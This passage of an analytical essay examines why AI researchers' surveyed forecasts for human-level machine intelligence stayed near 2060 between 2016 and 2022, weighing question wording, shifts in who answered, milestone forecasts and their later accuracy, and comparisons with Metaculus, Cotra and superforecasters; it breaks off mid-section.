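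If the looser wording brought the date forward by about ten years, the strict question would have produced a date around 2070 in 2019. The forecast date would then have moved later between 2016 and 2019 and earlier again by 2022, ending close to where it started.

However, this correction assumes that people give earlier dates for easier targets, and the answers about HLMI and FAOL suggest that they don't always. The new definition's references to current occupations and paid workers may also have made respondents think about jobs, which seems to lead to later forecasts. They might also have paid little attention to details such as the 90% threshold. Nobody can say with any confidence how many years to add to the 2019 date, so 2016 and 2022 remain the better pair to compare.

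### Can biased answers still show a trend?

Sarma and colleagues estimate that changing the framing within one definition can shift forecasts by ten to 15 years, slightly less than the 17-year gaps of 2022 and 2023. Even ten years is several times as far as the HLMI date moved between 2016 and 2022. In their 2025 article, Grace and colleagues conclude that combined answers to any one question may not be an accurate guide to when the event will happen. They cite an extreme example from Karger and colleagues (2023), who asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways. The answers differed by a factor of nearly a million, with much lower estimates from those who had seen example odds of unlikely events.

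This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know when human-level AI will arrive, but it matters less for judging whether researchers changed their minds. If the fixed-years form adds about the same number of years in every survey, the combined forecast will give the wrong dates but still show roughly how much they moved between surveys.

The combined dates from different surveys are comparable only if the mix of question forms also stays the same. If the two forms give dates 17 years apart, raising the share of fixed-years answers from 50% to 60% would move the combined date by nearly two years, about as much as the whole change from 2016 to 2022. Randomly assigning equal shares of people to each form makes such a shift unlikely. In 2023, for example, 875 people answered one form and 837 the other, a difference that would move the date by only a few months.

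The change between 2022 and 2023 doesn't appear to depend on the form, since both forms showed the same 12-year drop in the horizon. But in the group surveyed in 2016 and recontacted in 2019, Zhang and colleagues found a significant change among people with the fixed-years form (*p* = 0.03) and none among those with the fixed-probabilities form (*p* = 0.86). So few people answered each form that this difference may well be chance, but a trend can also depend on the form.

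People may also interpret the same wording differently from one survey to the next. In 2016, a researcher may have taken "every task" to mean tasks involving games, images and robots, while a researcher in 2022 who had used GPT-3 may have also thought of writing essays and computer programs.

The choice between asking about tasks and asking about occupations is harder to dismiss, because the two forecasts moved in opposite directions. From 2016 to 2022, the date for HLMI (tasks) moved one year earlier, while the date for FAOL (occupations) moved more than 25 years later. Both dates then moved earlier from 2022 to 2023. Sarma and colleagues describe the shift towards earlier dates as consistent across definitions, which is true of that last change but not of the previous six years.

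Adamczewski's proposal to combine HLMI and FAOL into one forecast would therefore change the result slightly. As a rough illustration, one can draw Weibull curves through the published 10% and 50% dates for each question and average the curves with equal weight. This gives a combined 50% date of about 2085 for the 2016 survey and about 2090 for the 2022 survey. The five-year difference is well within the sampling error, so it is not firm evidence that forecasts lengthened. But it also shows no sign of the shortening that one might have expected after GPT-3.

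## Could changes in who answered hide a shift?

The surveys of 2016, 2019 and 2022 mostly reached different people. If established researchers had moved their forecasts earlier while more cautious newcomers joined the field, the combined forecast could have stayed near 2060 even though many people had changed their minds. A change in who chose to reply could have had the same effect. The most direct check is to ask the same people again, and the only published results from doing so come from 2019.

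### The people who answered twice

Zhang and colleagues could follow 49 people who answered the same question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2016 and 2019. The year by which their combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2062 to 2076. The 10% year moved from 2037 to 2042, and the 90% year from 2105 to 2134. The chance they gave HLMI of arriving by 2060 fell from 47% to about 30%.

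The passing of time explains hardly any of this. On the group's 2016 curve, HLMI had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2025, so the fact that it hadn't arrived by 2019 should have barely moved the 50% date.

Still, the change was not statistically significant. The area between the group's two curves was 6.5 years, and about 10% of the shuffles in Zhang and colleagues' randomization test produced an area at least that large, compared with the usual threshold of 5%. With only 49 people and widely scattered answers, a few respondents can move the combined curve by years. But this doesn't show that the group's forecasts held steady either. The best estimate is still that they moved later, and there is no sign in the data of a shift toward earlier dates that the main samples missed.

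The two question formats gave different results, as the median answers show:

| | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance (27 people) | 17, 47, 97 | 20, 40, 100 |
| Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years (22 people) | 2%, 10%, 22% | 1%, 4%, 10% |

The figures of 17, 47 and 97 years are probably 20, 50 and 100 with three subtracted, so that both columns count from 2019. If so, the median 50% date on this form moved seven years earlier, from 2066 to 2059, while the 10% and 90% dates moved three years later. On the fixed-years form, the median chance within 40 years fell by more than half, even though that period now ended in 2059 instead of 2056. The 14-year lengthening therefore seems to come mainly from 22 people.

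Zhang and colleagues used a signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and checks whether those in one direction outweigh those in the other. It gave *p* values of 0.03 for the fixed-years form and 0.86 for the fixed-probabilities form. Running two tests raises the chance of a false positive, so the standard correction doubles the smaller value. That value is about 0.026 before rounding, and doubling it gives 0.051, just over the usual 0.05 threshold. The evidence that even the fixed-years half of the group moved later is therefore weak.

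Among the 27 people who answered the fixed-probabilities form, the mean number of years until a 50% chance fell from 453 to 125, so at least one of them must have cut their forecast by 328 years or more. The median fell only from 47 to 40. Such a large change by one person would have little effect on a combined forecast made from median parameters.

The people who replied were also not typical of the 2016 sample. Only 14% of them took their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply. Researchers from Asia tend to give earlier dates, which may be why the 49 had already given slightly later dates than the full sample in 2016. This difference makes them a poor guide to the rest of the sample, though it can't explain why their own forecasts changed.

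Answers from the earlier respondents whom AI Impacts recontacted in 2022 could have shown how individual researchers' forecasts changed between 2019 and 2022, the period in which GPT-3 appeared. But AI Impacts does not seem to have published these results, which are in neither its 2022 report nor the 2025 journal article. The published evidence on individuals therefore ends before GPT-3.

### A different mix of researchers

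The field had grown so much by 2022 that most people in that year's survey had not been in an earlier one. Even if everyone on the 2016 survey list had published at the same conferences again in 2021, they would have made up less than a fifth of that year's authors.

This turnover could matter because researchers from different regions give very different forecasts. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found that respondents with a first degree from Asia predicted a 50% chance of human-level AI within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with a first degree from North America. For the two countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 years (China) and 76 years (the United States). Where people took their first degree is only a stand-in for where they come from, and many of those with Asian degrees were working elsewhere when they answered.

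The gap appeared in every later survey, though its size varied. After adjustment for other characteristics, Asian graduates' forecast horizon was about 65% shorter than North American graduates' in 2016 and about 38% shorter in 2019. Grace and colleagues also found significantly earlier dates among Asian graduates in 2022 and 2023. In 2023, Asian graduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents did.

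Suppose that half of a sample studied in Asia and half in North America, and that everyone keeps the 2016 forecast for their region, which was 30 years for Asia and 74 for North America. The average is (30 + 74) / 2 = 52 years. If the Asian share rises to 60%, the average falls to 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 74 = 47.6 years, although nobody has changed their mind. If everyone had also moved their forecast four years later, the survey would have shown almost no change. The surveys average whole curves, but the effect is similar. With exponential curves like those of Ada, Ben and Carla, the same change in the mix moves the date by about four years.

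The actual mix changed much less than this. The shares below leave out respondents whose region is unknown:

| Region of first degree | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 33% | 39% | 39% |
| Europe | 30% | 29% | 31% |
| North America | 28% | 27% | 26% |
| Elsewhere | 9% | 5% | 4% |

The Asian share rose by six percentage points between 2016 and 2019, offset mostly by a fall in the "elsewhere" share rather than the North American share. Part of the rise may be due to different regional categories, since the 2016 count lists the Middle East separately and the later counts may include some of those countries in Asia.

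The 2016 regression suggests a horizon of roughly 50 years for European graduates and 24 years for those from elsewhere, though the second figure is based on very few people. Combining these with the published figures of 30 and 74 years gives an average horizon of between 47 and 48 years for all three mixes of respondents. Even if the whole six-point rise had come out of North America's share, the average date would have been less than three years earlier.

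Grace and colleagues do not report regional shares for 2022. But for a change in who answered to hide a ten-year shortening of the forecast that year, about 23 percentage points of the sample would have had to move from the Asian group to the North American group. The Asian share would have dropped from 39% in 2019 to about 16% in 2022, then returned to 39% a year later. That is hard to believe, especially because the 2022 survey went to a random half of the authors.

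Other measurable changes in the field matter even less. Neither seniority nor citation counts predicted the date respondents gave in 2016 or in 2023, so an influx of doctoral students should not have moved the overall forecast. The share of respondents working in industry rose from 21% in 2016 to 35% in 2019, but Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the forecasts of academics and others.

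Differences that nobody measured are harder to rule out. For example, researchers' reasons for joining the field can't be looked up as easily as their degrees and citations. Someone who took up machine learning in 2018 because of its recent successes might expect more from it than someone who had worked on it through less successful years. Along with the looser definition, such newcomers could explain part of the 16-year gap in 2019 between the main sample and the people surveyed for a second time. The 2019 regression doesn't support this idea, though. Years since the first degree did not significantly predict forecasts, and the estimate leans towards earlier dates among older researchers.

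### The people who did not answer

To see whether the authors who never replied differed from those who did, the researchers looked up public information about random samples of non-respondents.

The surveys underrepresented senior and industry researchers, but those characteristics showed no clear link to the forecast date. In 2016, non-respondents averaged 4,528 citations and 11.1 years in the field, compared with 2,741 citations and 8.6 years for respondents. Women made up 10% of non-respondents and 5% of respondents. In 2019, doctoral students accounted for 33% of respondents and 20% of non-respondents, and respondents were more likely to work in academia. In the 2023 comparison, people in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average author.

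Region is linked to forecasts, and Asian graduates seem to reply slightly less often. They made up 31% of respondents and 34% of non-respondents in 2016, and 39% and 43% in 2019, although neither difference is statistically significant. In 2023 they were 84% as likely to reply as the average author. Correcting for this would raise their share of the 2023 sample from 39% to about 46%. Since they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, the overall forecast would move by less than one year. The shortfall was about the same size each time, so it would hardly affect the comparison between surveys.

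No published study compares respondents with non-respondents for 2022, the year that matters most here. Only 73% of that year's respondents finished the questionnaire, compared with 95% in 2023, and those who stopped early may have differed from the rest. But most of them seem to have given their forecasts before stopping. In 2022, 461 people gave usable forecasts of HLMI and another 202 gave usable forecasts of full automation of labor (FAOL). Together they make up 90% of the 738 respondents, almost exactly the same proportion as in 2023.

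The 2019 survey has a larger gap between respondents and forecasters, because 214 of its 524 respondents gave no forecast. The check for that year compares all 524 with people who never replied, so it is weaker evidence that the 289 whose answers were used to calculate the forecast date were representative.

Critics have objected that people worried about AI are more likely to take part. Katja Grace replied in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. She mainly defended the finding that the median researcher gives at least a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, and relied mostly on the 2023 survey.

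Grace accepts that researchers who specialize in preventing AI catastrophes probably reply more often, but argues that they are too few to matter. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought little or very little about these effects gave the same median risk of 5%.

The invitation mentions only the future of AI progress, and extinction first comes up on the third page of questions. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. Each version drew replies from 8% or 9% of recipients before further reminders. Grace changed other parts of the invitation at the same time, so this was not a careful experiment. Grace concedes that non-response bias is hard to eliminate and that the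 team could test for it better, for example by paying some people much more than the usual $50.

This is a good defence of the median risk estimate, since removing the most interested people leaves it unchanged. It is a less direct defence of the HLMI date, because Grace does not report dates for people who had thought little about the subject. The 2019 regression gives the date a little support, since respondents who knew more about AI safety did not give significantly earlier dates, and the estimate leans slightly towards later ones. The share of respondents who said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive also seems to have been stable, at 8% in 2016 and 7.6% in 2023.

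The objection also doesn't explain why researchers seemed not to react to GPT-3. If worried people expect HLMI sooner, and more of them took part in 2022 because the survey had become well known, the 2022 date would have come out too early. Researchers in general would then have shortened their forecasts even less than the survey suggests, or lengthened them. A real shortening would be hidden only if people who expected HLMI soon had become less likely to answer, and none of the comparisons show signs of that.

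### Other surveys of researchers

The conference authors who replied in 2016 do not appear to have been an unusual group, because another survey from around that time produced similar dates. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) reports answers collected in January and February 2017 from 200 authors at two general AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 for the AI authors and 2065 for the robotics experts. Grace and colleagues compared these dates with the 2057 date from their own 2016 respondents and concluded that experts outside machine learning held much the same view.

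The agreement is only approximate. Walsh took his definition, "most human professions", from the earlier survey that Grace and colleagues had used as a model. It is looser than the definition in their own survey, though they describe the two questions as almost identical. With the stricter wording, Walsh's experts might have given later dates than the conference authors did. His respondents also had to choose from a short list of dates with nothing between 2050 and 2075, so Walsh interpolated between those two options to get 2061 and 2065.

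The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran that earlier survey in 2012 and 2013, and their 170 respondents gave a median date of 2040. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, a specialty that aims to build machines with broad human-like abilities. This group had a response rate of 64%, against 31% overall, and typically gave earlier dates. Walsh suspected that researchers outside this specialty would be more cautious, and those he surveyed put the same milestone more than 20 years later. The two surveys were several years apart, so the choice of respondents may not explain the whole difference, but the gap shows how much that choice could matter. The surveys of NeurIPS and ICML authors avoid most of this problem because they drew on the same two conferences each time.

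Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at AI conferences in the summer of 2018. They asked when AI could automate given percentages of the tasks that people are currently paid to do, rather than "every task". The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of these tasks by 2043 and 99% by 2068. The 99% target is closer to HLMI, and its date is within a decade of 2060.

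Zhang and colleagues reviewed 19 surveys going back to 1972 and found that most combined forecasts published since 2016 fell between 2040 and 2070, so a forecast near 2060 was ordinary among AI researchers in the late 2010s. But Walsh and Gruetzemacher both collected their answers before GPT-3 was released, so their surveys cannot show whether other AI researchers reacted to it more strongly than the conference authors did.

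## Did researchers change their forecasts for nearer achievements?

Respondents also forecast when AI would reach narrower goals, such as folding laundry, writing a school essay or proving a theorem worth publishing. Forecasts for a few of these milestones moved by decades, while the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) stayed near 2060. But the published summaries differ on the general direction. Zhang and colleagues found that forecasts for 13 of 18 milestones moved earlier between 2016 and 2019. Grace and colleagues found that forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks were later in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016.

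### Feasible or achieved

The 2016 questionnaire had 32 milestones, and respondents expected 20 of them within ten years. Each person saw only a few, so every milestone forecast comes from a small group. The smallest group in 2016 had 24 people, according to Grace and colleagues, and the average group in 2019 had about 36.

In 2016 and 2022, respondents estimated when a task would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. In 2019, Zhang's team instead asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public", because that is easier to check.

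One milestone was to beat the best human players at Angry Birds, a video game in which players knock down towers with a catapult. No program had done so by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote, but the winners of the yearly AI contest have mostly been academic groups with modest computing power. A rich laboratory might have managed it with some effort, which would make the milestone feasible but not achieved. The contest's organizers doubted that even a rich laboratory could have done it.

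A task must be feasible before anyone can achieve it, so people with unchanged views should have given later dates in 2019, when the survey asked about achievement instead of feasibility. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an earlier date in 2019 must reflect a real change in beliefs, while a later one may reflect only the new wording.

That reasoning works only if nothing else changed, but some of the questions did. The 2016 respondents who got the fixed-years form estimated the chance of each milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years, while those in 2019 estimated it within 1, 5 and 10 years. The history essay changed from a high-school assignment to a ten-page essay for a college class. Assembling LEGO sets became easier because the new version allowed specialized robots.

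### What moved between 2016 and 2019

Zhang and colleagues' count of 13 comes from their median-parameters method. They also published dates calculated by averaging the respondents' curves, the method used for the 2016 and 2022 surveys. These are the years for a 50% chance:

| Milestone | Median parameters, 2016 → 2019 | Mean of curves, 2016 → 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2059.9 → 2030.6 | 2050.3 → 2031.8 |
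| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2058.8 → 2034.1 | 2049.5 → 2034.8 |
| Prove publishable theorems | 2056.0 → 2044.1 | 2059.8 → 2041.8 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2033.7 → 2024.3 | 2025.3 → 2023.0 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2035.3 → 2028.4 | 2024.8 → 2026.8 |
| Write simple Python code | 2031.4 → 2028.3 | 2024.7 → 2027.6 |
| Write a history essay | 2025.3 → 2026.9 | 2026.0 → 2026.3 |
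| Fold laundry | 2024.1 → 2026.2 | 2022.1 → 2025.8 |
| **Moved earlier, all 18 milestones** | **13** | **7** |

The middle one of the 18 changes is about three and a half years earlier when calculated with median parameters, but a few months later with averaged curves. Both methods show much earlier forecasts for the bestseller, publishable theorems and the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates.

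Some of the other shifts in the first column probably come from the calculation. In 2016, people who named years for the LEGO task gave a median of ten years for a 50% chance, and those who named probabilities gave a median of 58% within ten years. Both answers imply a date of 2026 or slightly earlier, but the median-parameters date is 2035. Taking the medians of the shape and scale separately can produce such gaps. The 2016 date for sorting images of unfamiliar objects into classes has the same problem, with median answers of 4.5 years on one form and a 50% chance within ten years on the other, but a median-parameters date of almost 2035.

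The three big changes don't depend on this. Among people who answered in years, a question format that stayed the same, the median wait for a 50% chance fell from 35 years to 12.5 for the Putnam, from 50 to 20 for theorems and from 30 to 15 for the bestseller. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the bestseller forecast may reflect advances in language processing based on transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-2 and its successors.

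The significance tests gave mixed results, partly because the groups were so small. When Zhang and colleagues compared the area between the 2016 and 2019 curves, three milestones differed at the 5% level: the Putnam (*p* = 0.01), Atari (*p* = 0.001) and the image task (*p* = 0.0002). The Putnam result would not be significant after Holm's correction for 18 tests. Even without a correction, the difference was not quite significant for the bestseller (*p* = 0.055) and far from significant for the theorems (*p* = 0.27). A joint test of all the milestones was significant for the area between the curves (*p* = 0.003) but not for the largest vertical gap between them (*p* = 0.41). A significant result could also be partly due to the new horizons on the fixed-years form, which affect the fitted curves.

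People who answered both surveys did not significantly change their milestone forecasts overall. Those who named years gave somewhat later ones in 2022 (*p* = 0.04), but the switch in wording from "feasible" to "achieved" could explain that.

### Why the two counts disagree

The two comparisons conflict partly because they use different methods. Grace and colleagues averaged curves, and by that method the forecasts for most milestones had already moved to later dates in 2019.

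The choice of tasks seems to matter much less. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander listed the median 2016 and 2022 dates for all 32 milestones, using the answers of people who named years. Five medians moved earlier and 27 moved later. Among the 18 milestones that Zhang's team used, four moved earlier and 14 later, which is very close to the three and 15 that Grace and colleagues report for their 18.

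Counting how many forecasts moved earlier or later also treats a one-year delay the same as a shift of several decades. Of the 27 medians that moved later, eight moved by only one year, from 2026 to 2027. For each of these, the median answer fell from ten years in 2016 to five in 2022, so the expected wait halved. The median date for publishable theorems moved 29 years earlier, the Putnam 24 and the bestseller 14. Because of these three, the mean change across all 32 milestones was only about one year later, while the median change was three years later.

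Alexander notes that this median is halfway between two extremes. The change would have been zero if respondents had kept the same calendar dates, and six years if they had still placed the milestones the same number of years away. Somewhat later dates are reasonable for tasks that AI still couldn't do in 2022. However, Grace's team kept every milestone on the list, including ones AI had already reached, and respondents gave later dates for some of those too.

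Most of the large changes came before GPT-3. Among people who named years, the median date for the Putnam was 2051 in 2016, about 2031 in 2019 and 2027 in 2022. The dates for theorems and the bestseller also moved much earlier by 2019, then about two years earlier again by 2022. The 2019 dates come from only about 20 people per milestone, but the "achieved" wording should have made them later, so the early change was, if anything, larger than they suggest. The broader shift towards earlier dates came after 2022. In the year to autumn 2023, 21 of the 32 forecasts moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average change of one year earlier.

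### Do the milestones feed into the date for HLMI?

In 2016, the respondents' averaged forecasts were 2060 for AI proving publishable theorems, one of the hardest tasks on the list, and 2061 for HLMI, which covers every task. By 2019, the forecast for theorems was 18 years earlier, at 2042, while the forecast for HLMI was still close to 2060.

This isn't necessarily a mistake, since the date for HLMI depends on whichever task takes longest. A researcher who expects robotics to take longest can become much more optimistic about proving theorems without changing their HLMI date.

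Zhang and colleagues found no significant relationship between people's forecasts for individual milestones and their forecasts for human-level AI, although one would expect people who are generally optimistic about AI to give early dates for both. They used 782 milestone forecasts from 266 respondents in 2019. Two versions of a regression predicted the number of years until each milestone from the same person's number of years until human-level AI, both on a logarithmic scale (*p* = 0.70 and *p* = 0.79). The models allowed for some milestones being harder than others.

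The estimated effect is also small. In the first version the coefficient is 0.067, so someone who expects human-level AI to take twice as long as a colleague expects would predict a wait only about 5% longer for a given milestone (2^0.067 is 1.05). Given the standard error, the true figure could be anywhere from 16% shorter to 31% longer. A modest link is therefore possible, but the data rule out a proportional one, in which the wait for the milestone would also be twice as long.

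Careless answers could make a real link look weaker, because random error in the HLMI forecasts pulls the estimate towards zero. But answers that noisy can't reflect a very settled view of the future. The simplest reading is that few respondents work out the HLMI date from the steps that lead to it. Most seem to treat it as a separate question, so even a drastic change in what they expect from AI in mathematics or writing might not change their HLMI forecast.

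### How accurate were the forecasts by early 2023?

According to Zhang and colleagues, AI had reached two of the 2016 survey's milestones by 1 January 2022. Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat top players at poker in July 2019, about two years before the date by which respondents had given this a 50% chance of happening. DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on the Atari games in March 2020. The 2016 respondents had forecast this for late 2033. The 2019 respondents, surveyed about half a year before the announcement, forecast it for 2024.

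To estimate how many milestones should have been met by then according to the 2016 forecasts, the team ran 10,000 simulations using each milestone's forecast probability of having happened. The average was 3.9, and 95% of the simulations gave between one and seven. The actual count of two is within that range. The range should probably be wider, because the simulation treats milestones as independent when one breakthrough can deliver several at once. Progress up to 2022 was not visibly faster than forecast, which matters for whether researchers had reason to revise their long-range date.

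The count of two is strict, however. Zhang and colleagues note that language models might already have been able to write the essay or answer simple factual questions, but they knew of nobody who had tested this. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Patrick Levermore (2023) judged the milestones more generously and could also consider ChatGPT. Levermore counted 10 of the 32 milestones as met by February 2023, compared with about nine implied by the forecasts.

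Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if AI met the milestone, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The 2016 respondents scored 0.19. They would have scored worse, 0.26 or 0.27, if their dates had all been one and a half times as far away, or as near. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the milestones, the score rose to 0.31, which suggests that respondents had some idea of which milestones AI would meet first.

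This score is respectable, but someone who knew only that AI would meet 10 of the 32 milestones, and gave each the same 31% chance, would have scored 0.21. So the respondents were about right on the overall pace but only slightly informative about which milestones AI would meet. Levermore found that progress was faster than the respondents expected in writing and programming, and slower in games and robotics.

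Alexander scored the same forecasts later in 2023 and judged that six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later. Only the Angry Birds milestone had missed the date by which respondents gave it a 90% chance. Alexander was especially impressed by the forecast for the school essay, which the 2016 respondents who named years had put in 2023, the year AI met that milestone by this scoring. Respondents who named probabilities instead gave a median chance of 25% within ten years and 50% within twenty, which points to 2036. The published forecast, which combines both groups, was 2026.

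The 2022 forecasts did far worse. Alexander found that nine milestones came earlier than respondents had expected, eight of them outside the respondents' 90% intervals. None came later, but this means little because hardly any of the forecast dates had passed when Alexander wrote. Alexander's judges thought that ChatGPT, released less than four months after the survey closed, met five milestones that respondents had put between four and ten years away. Respondents also expected AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although Pluribus had beaten a former champion in 2019.

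Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about a task that AI had already mastered. That can't explain their forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT met, because AI had not yet met them at the time of the survey. It is also hard to judge what counts as success. Alexander's tables are inconsistent about speech transcription, which they mark as achieved when scoring the 2016 forecasts but as unachieved when scoring the 2022 ones.

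### The position in late 2026

Each date below is the survey year plus the median number of years given by respondents who answered in years. Alexander and the judges supplied the outcomes up to 2023.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2019 survey | 2022 survey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History essay | 2023 | 2029 (college essay) | 2025 | Met in 2023 |
| Simple Python code | 2026 | 2029 | 2025 | Met in 2021 |
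| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2021.5 | 2029 | 2027 | Not met by 2023 |
| Putnam competition | 2051 | 2031.5 | 2027 | Almost certainly within reach by 2026 |
| Publishable theorems | 2066 | 2039 | 2037 | AI solving major open problems in 2026 |

The 2016 forecast for Python was five years too late, and both forms of the question gave the same result. But respondents that year also expected robots to match a clothing-store employee at folding laundry by late 2021, and robots still couldn't do so two years later.

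The forecasts for mathematics were off by much more. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of these seven problems. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. AI also scored 94% in September on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers. The Putnam also uses problems with known solutions and is meant for undergraduates, so systems this strong should be able to match its best entrants.

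The theorem milestone also requires the system to think up the theorems it proves. Solving problems that mathematicians have already posed doesn't demonstrate that ability. The median forecast for proving results that top journals would publish was about 40 years too late in 2016 and still about ten years too late in 2022.

Later respondents also expected AI to take decades to solve famous problems. From 2023, Grace's team asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. Todd notes that in December 2024 the median answer from more than 1,000 researchers was about 2054. OpenAI announced its solution less than two years after that survey.

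## Which other forecasters moved in the same years, and can they be compared?

While the conference authors' date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) stayed near 2060, some other forecasters moved theirs earlier by ten years or more. The clearest records come from the users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, and from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risks. But they were forecasting different events under different conditions. And in 2022, a group of forecasters with strong track records gave dates as late as the conference authors'.

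### The forecasts that moved

Metaculus has two main questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an easier one based on four tests and a harder one that also requires robotic skills. Anthony (2020) posted the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, on 18 January 2020, about four months before OpenAI published GPT-3. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* puts the users' combined forecast in early 2020 about 25 years after January 2026, or around 2051. By August 2020 the forecast had fallen to about 2032. It then moved later, reaching 2047 in October 2021, before dropping to 2033 in April 2022. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), Alexander called the April drop the sharpest in the question's history, but pointed out that the forecast had already been at 2033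 in 2020.

The forecast for the harder question followed a similar course. A plot in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* shows it drifting later throughout 2021 and falling steeply in early 2022. A reply to Gaensbauer's *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines…* (2022) gives a median of 2045 on 20 April 2022, with a quarter of the probability before 2032 and another quarter after 2067. By 31 October the median was 2040, and the easier question stood at 2028, as Hadshar notes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

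Metaculus users did not foresee how far the site's top forecasters would move their date for AGI. Until late April 2022, users could predict the date those forecasters would give on 1 July. Their final median was May 2035, but the top forecasters gave June 2030, according to Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first…* (2020). AI Impacts was then midway through its 2022 survey.

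Cotra forecast when "transformative AI", software that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would arrive. Her median date moved from about 2050 in her 2020 forecast to about 2040 in her 2022 forecast. Her probability that it would arrive by 2036 rose from about 15% to about 35%, though she expected her numbers to remain volatile. Her 2020 date was typical among people who think a lot about AI risk. On LessWrong, an online forum where many of them write, the combined median in *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines* (2020) was June 2047.

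| Forecasters | Event | Earlier forecast | Forecast in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | Easier AGI question | About 2051 (early 2020), 2032 (August 2020), 2047 (October 2021) | 2032 or 2033 (April), 2028 (October) |
| Metaculus users | Harder AGI question | About 2057 (before the 2022 drop) | 2045 (April), 2040 (October) |
| Cotra | Transformative AI | About 2050 (2020) | About 2040 |
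| Conference authors | HLMI | 2061 (2016) | 2060 |
| Tournament superforecasters | "Advanced AI" | | 2060 |
| Tournament AI experts | "Advanced AI" | | 2046 |

The 2057 figure is an inference from a 2022 summary by one of the tournament's teams. Hadshar quotes the team as putting Metaculus's AGI date at 2042, after a drop of 15 years "in recent months".

### Superforecasters gave late dates too

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over four months in 2022, and participants made their last changes on 31 October. Of the 169 forecasters, 80 were "superforecasters", who had done unusually well in earlier tournaments on shorter-term questions. The other 89 were experts on AI or on other risks. All the forecasters worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could earn rewards for accuracy and persuasive arguments, so they probably thought much longer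 about their answers than the survey respondents did.

The superforecasters' median date for a 50% chance of "advanced AI" was 2060, the same year that the conference authors gave for HLMI, but the superforecasters' target was easier. It required a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, answer questions across many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play. The system did not have to do physical work or be cheaper than a person. For a target as hard as HLMI, the superforecasters would presumably have given a later date than the conference authors did.

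Another question, from the project's survey after the tournament, supports this. The superforecasters gave a median chance of only 13% that AGI would exist by 2070. The definition was much closer to HLMI, since it required cheap AI systems that could fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation. The conference authors' combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2060.

The tournament's AI experts gave 2046 as their date for advanced AI, but only nine of them answered, and they can hardly represent thousands of conference authors. In the later survey, 23 AI experts gave AGI a 20% chance by 2070. The tournament experts' date may therefore be earlier partly because their target was easier to reach.

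Superforecasters' answers varied with the wording of the questions, as answers to the conference surveys did, so even people with excellent forecasting records evidently struggle with these questions. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072. They also gave a median chance of 3.8% that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only 3% that it would do so by 2100, even though an event can't be less likely to happen by a later date.

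The tournament took place only once, so it can't show whether superforecasters had changed their dates since 2016, but it does offer some evidence about how readily people change their minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially move the specialists or the superforecasters towards each other's views, even though participants had an incentive to share their best arguments. At least one team had discussed Metaculus's drop, Cotra's update and the 2022 conference survey, so superforecasters could know that others had moved and still give 2060.

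The superforecasters' late dates weren't necessarily reliable. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, participants underestimated AI progress on the questions that had since resolved, and superforecasters underestimated it most. Samotsvety, a small group of successful forecasters, expected AGI sooner. In January 2023 it gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030 and 63% by 2050, and a curve in the discussion of *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* reaches 50% in 2042. But Samotsvety gave those figures after ChatGPT came out, while the tournament closed a month before ChatGPT's release.

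### Different events

Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the conditions of the easier Metaculus question. One system must be able to do all of the following:

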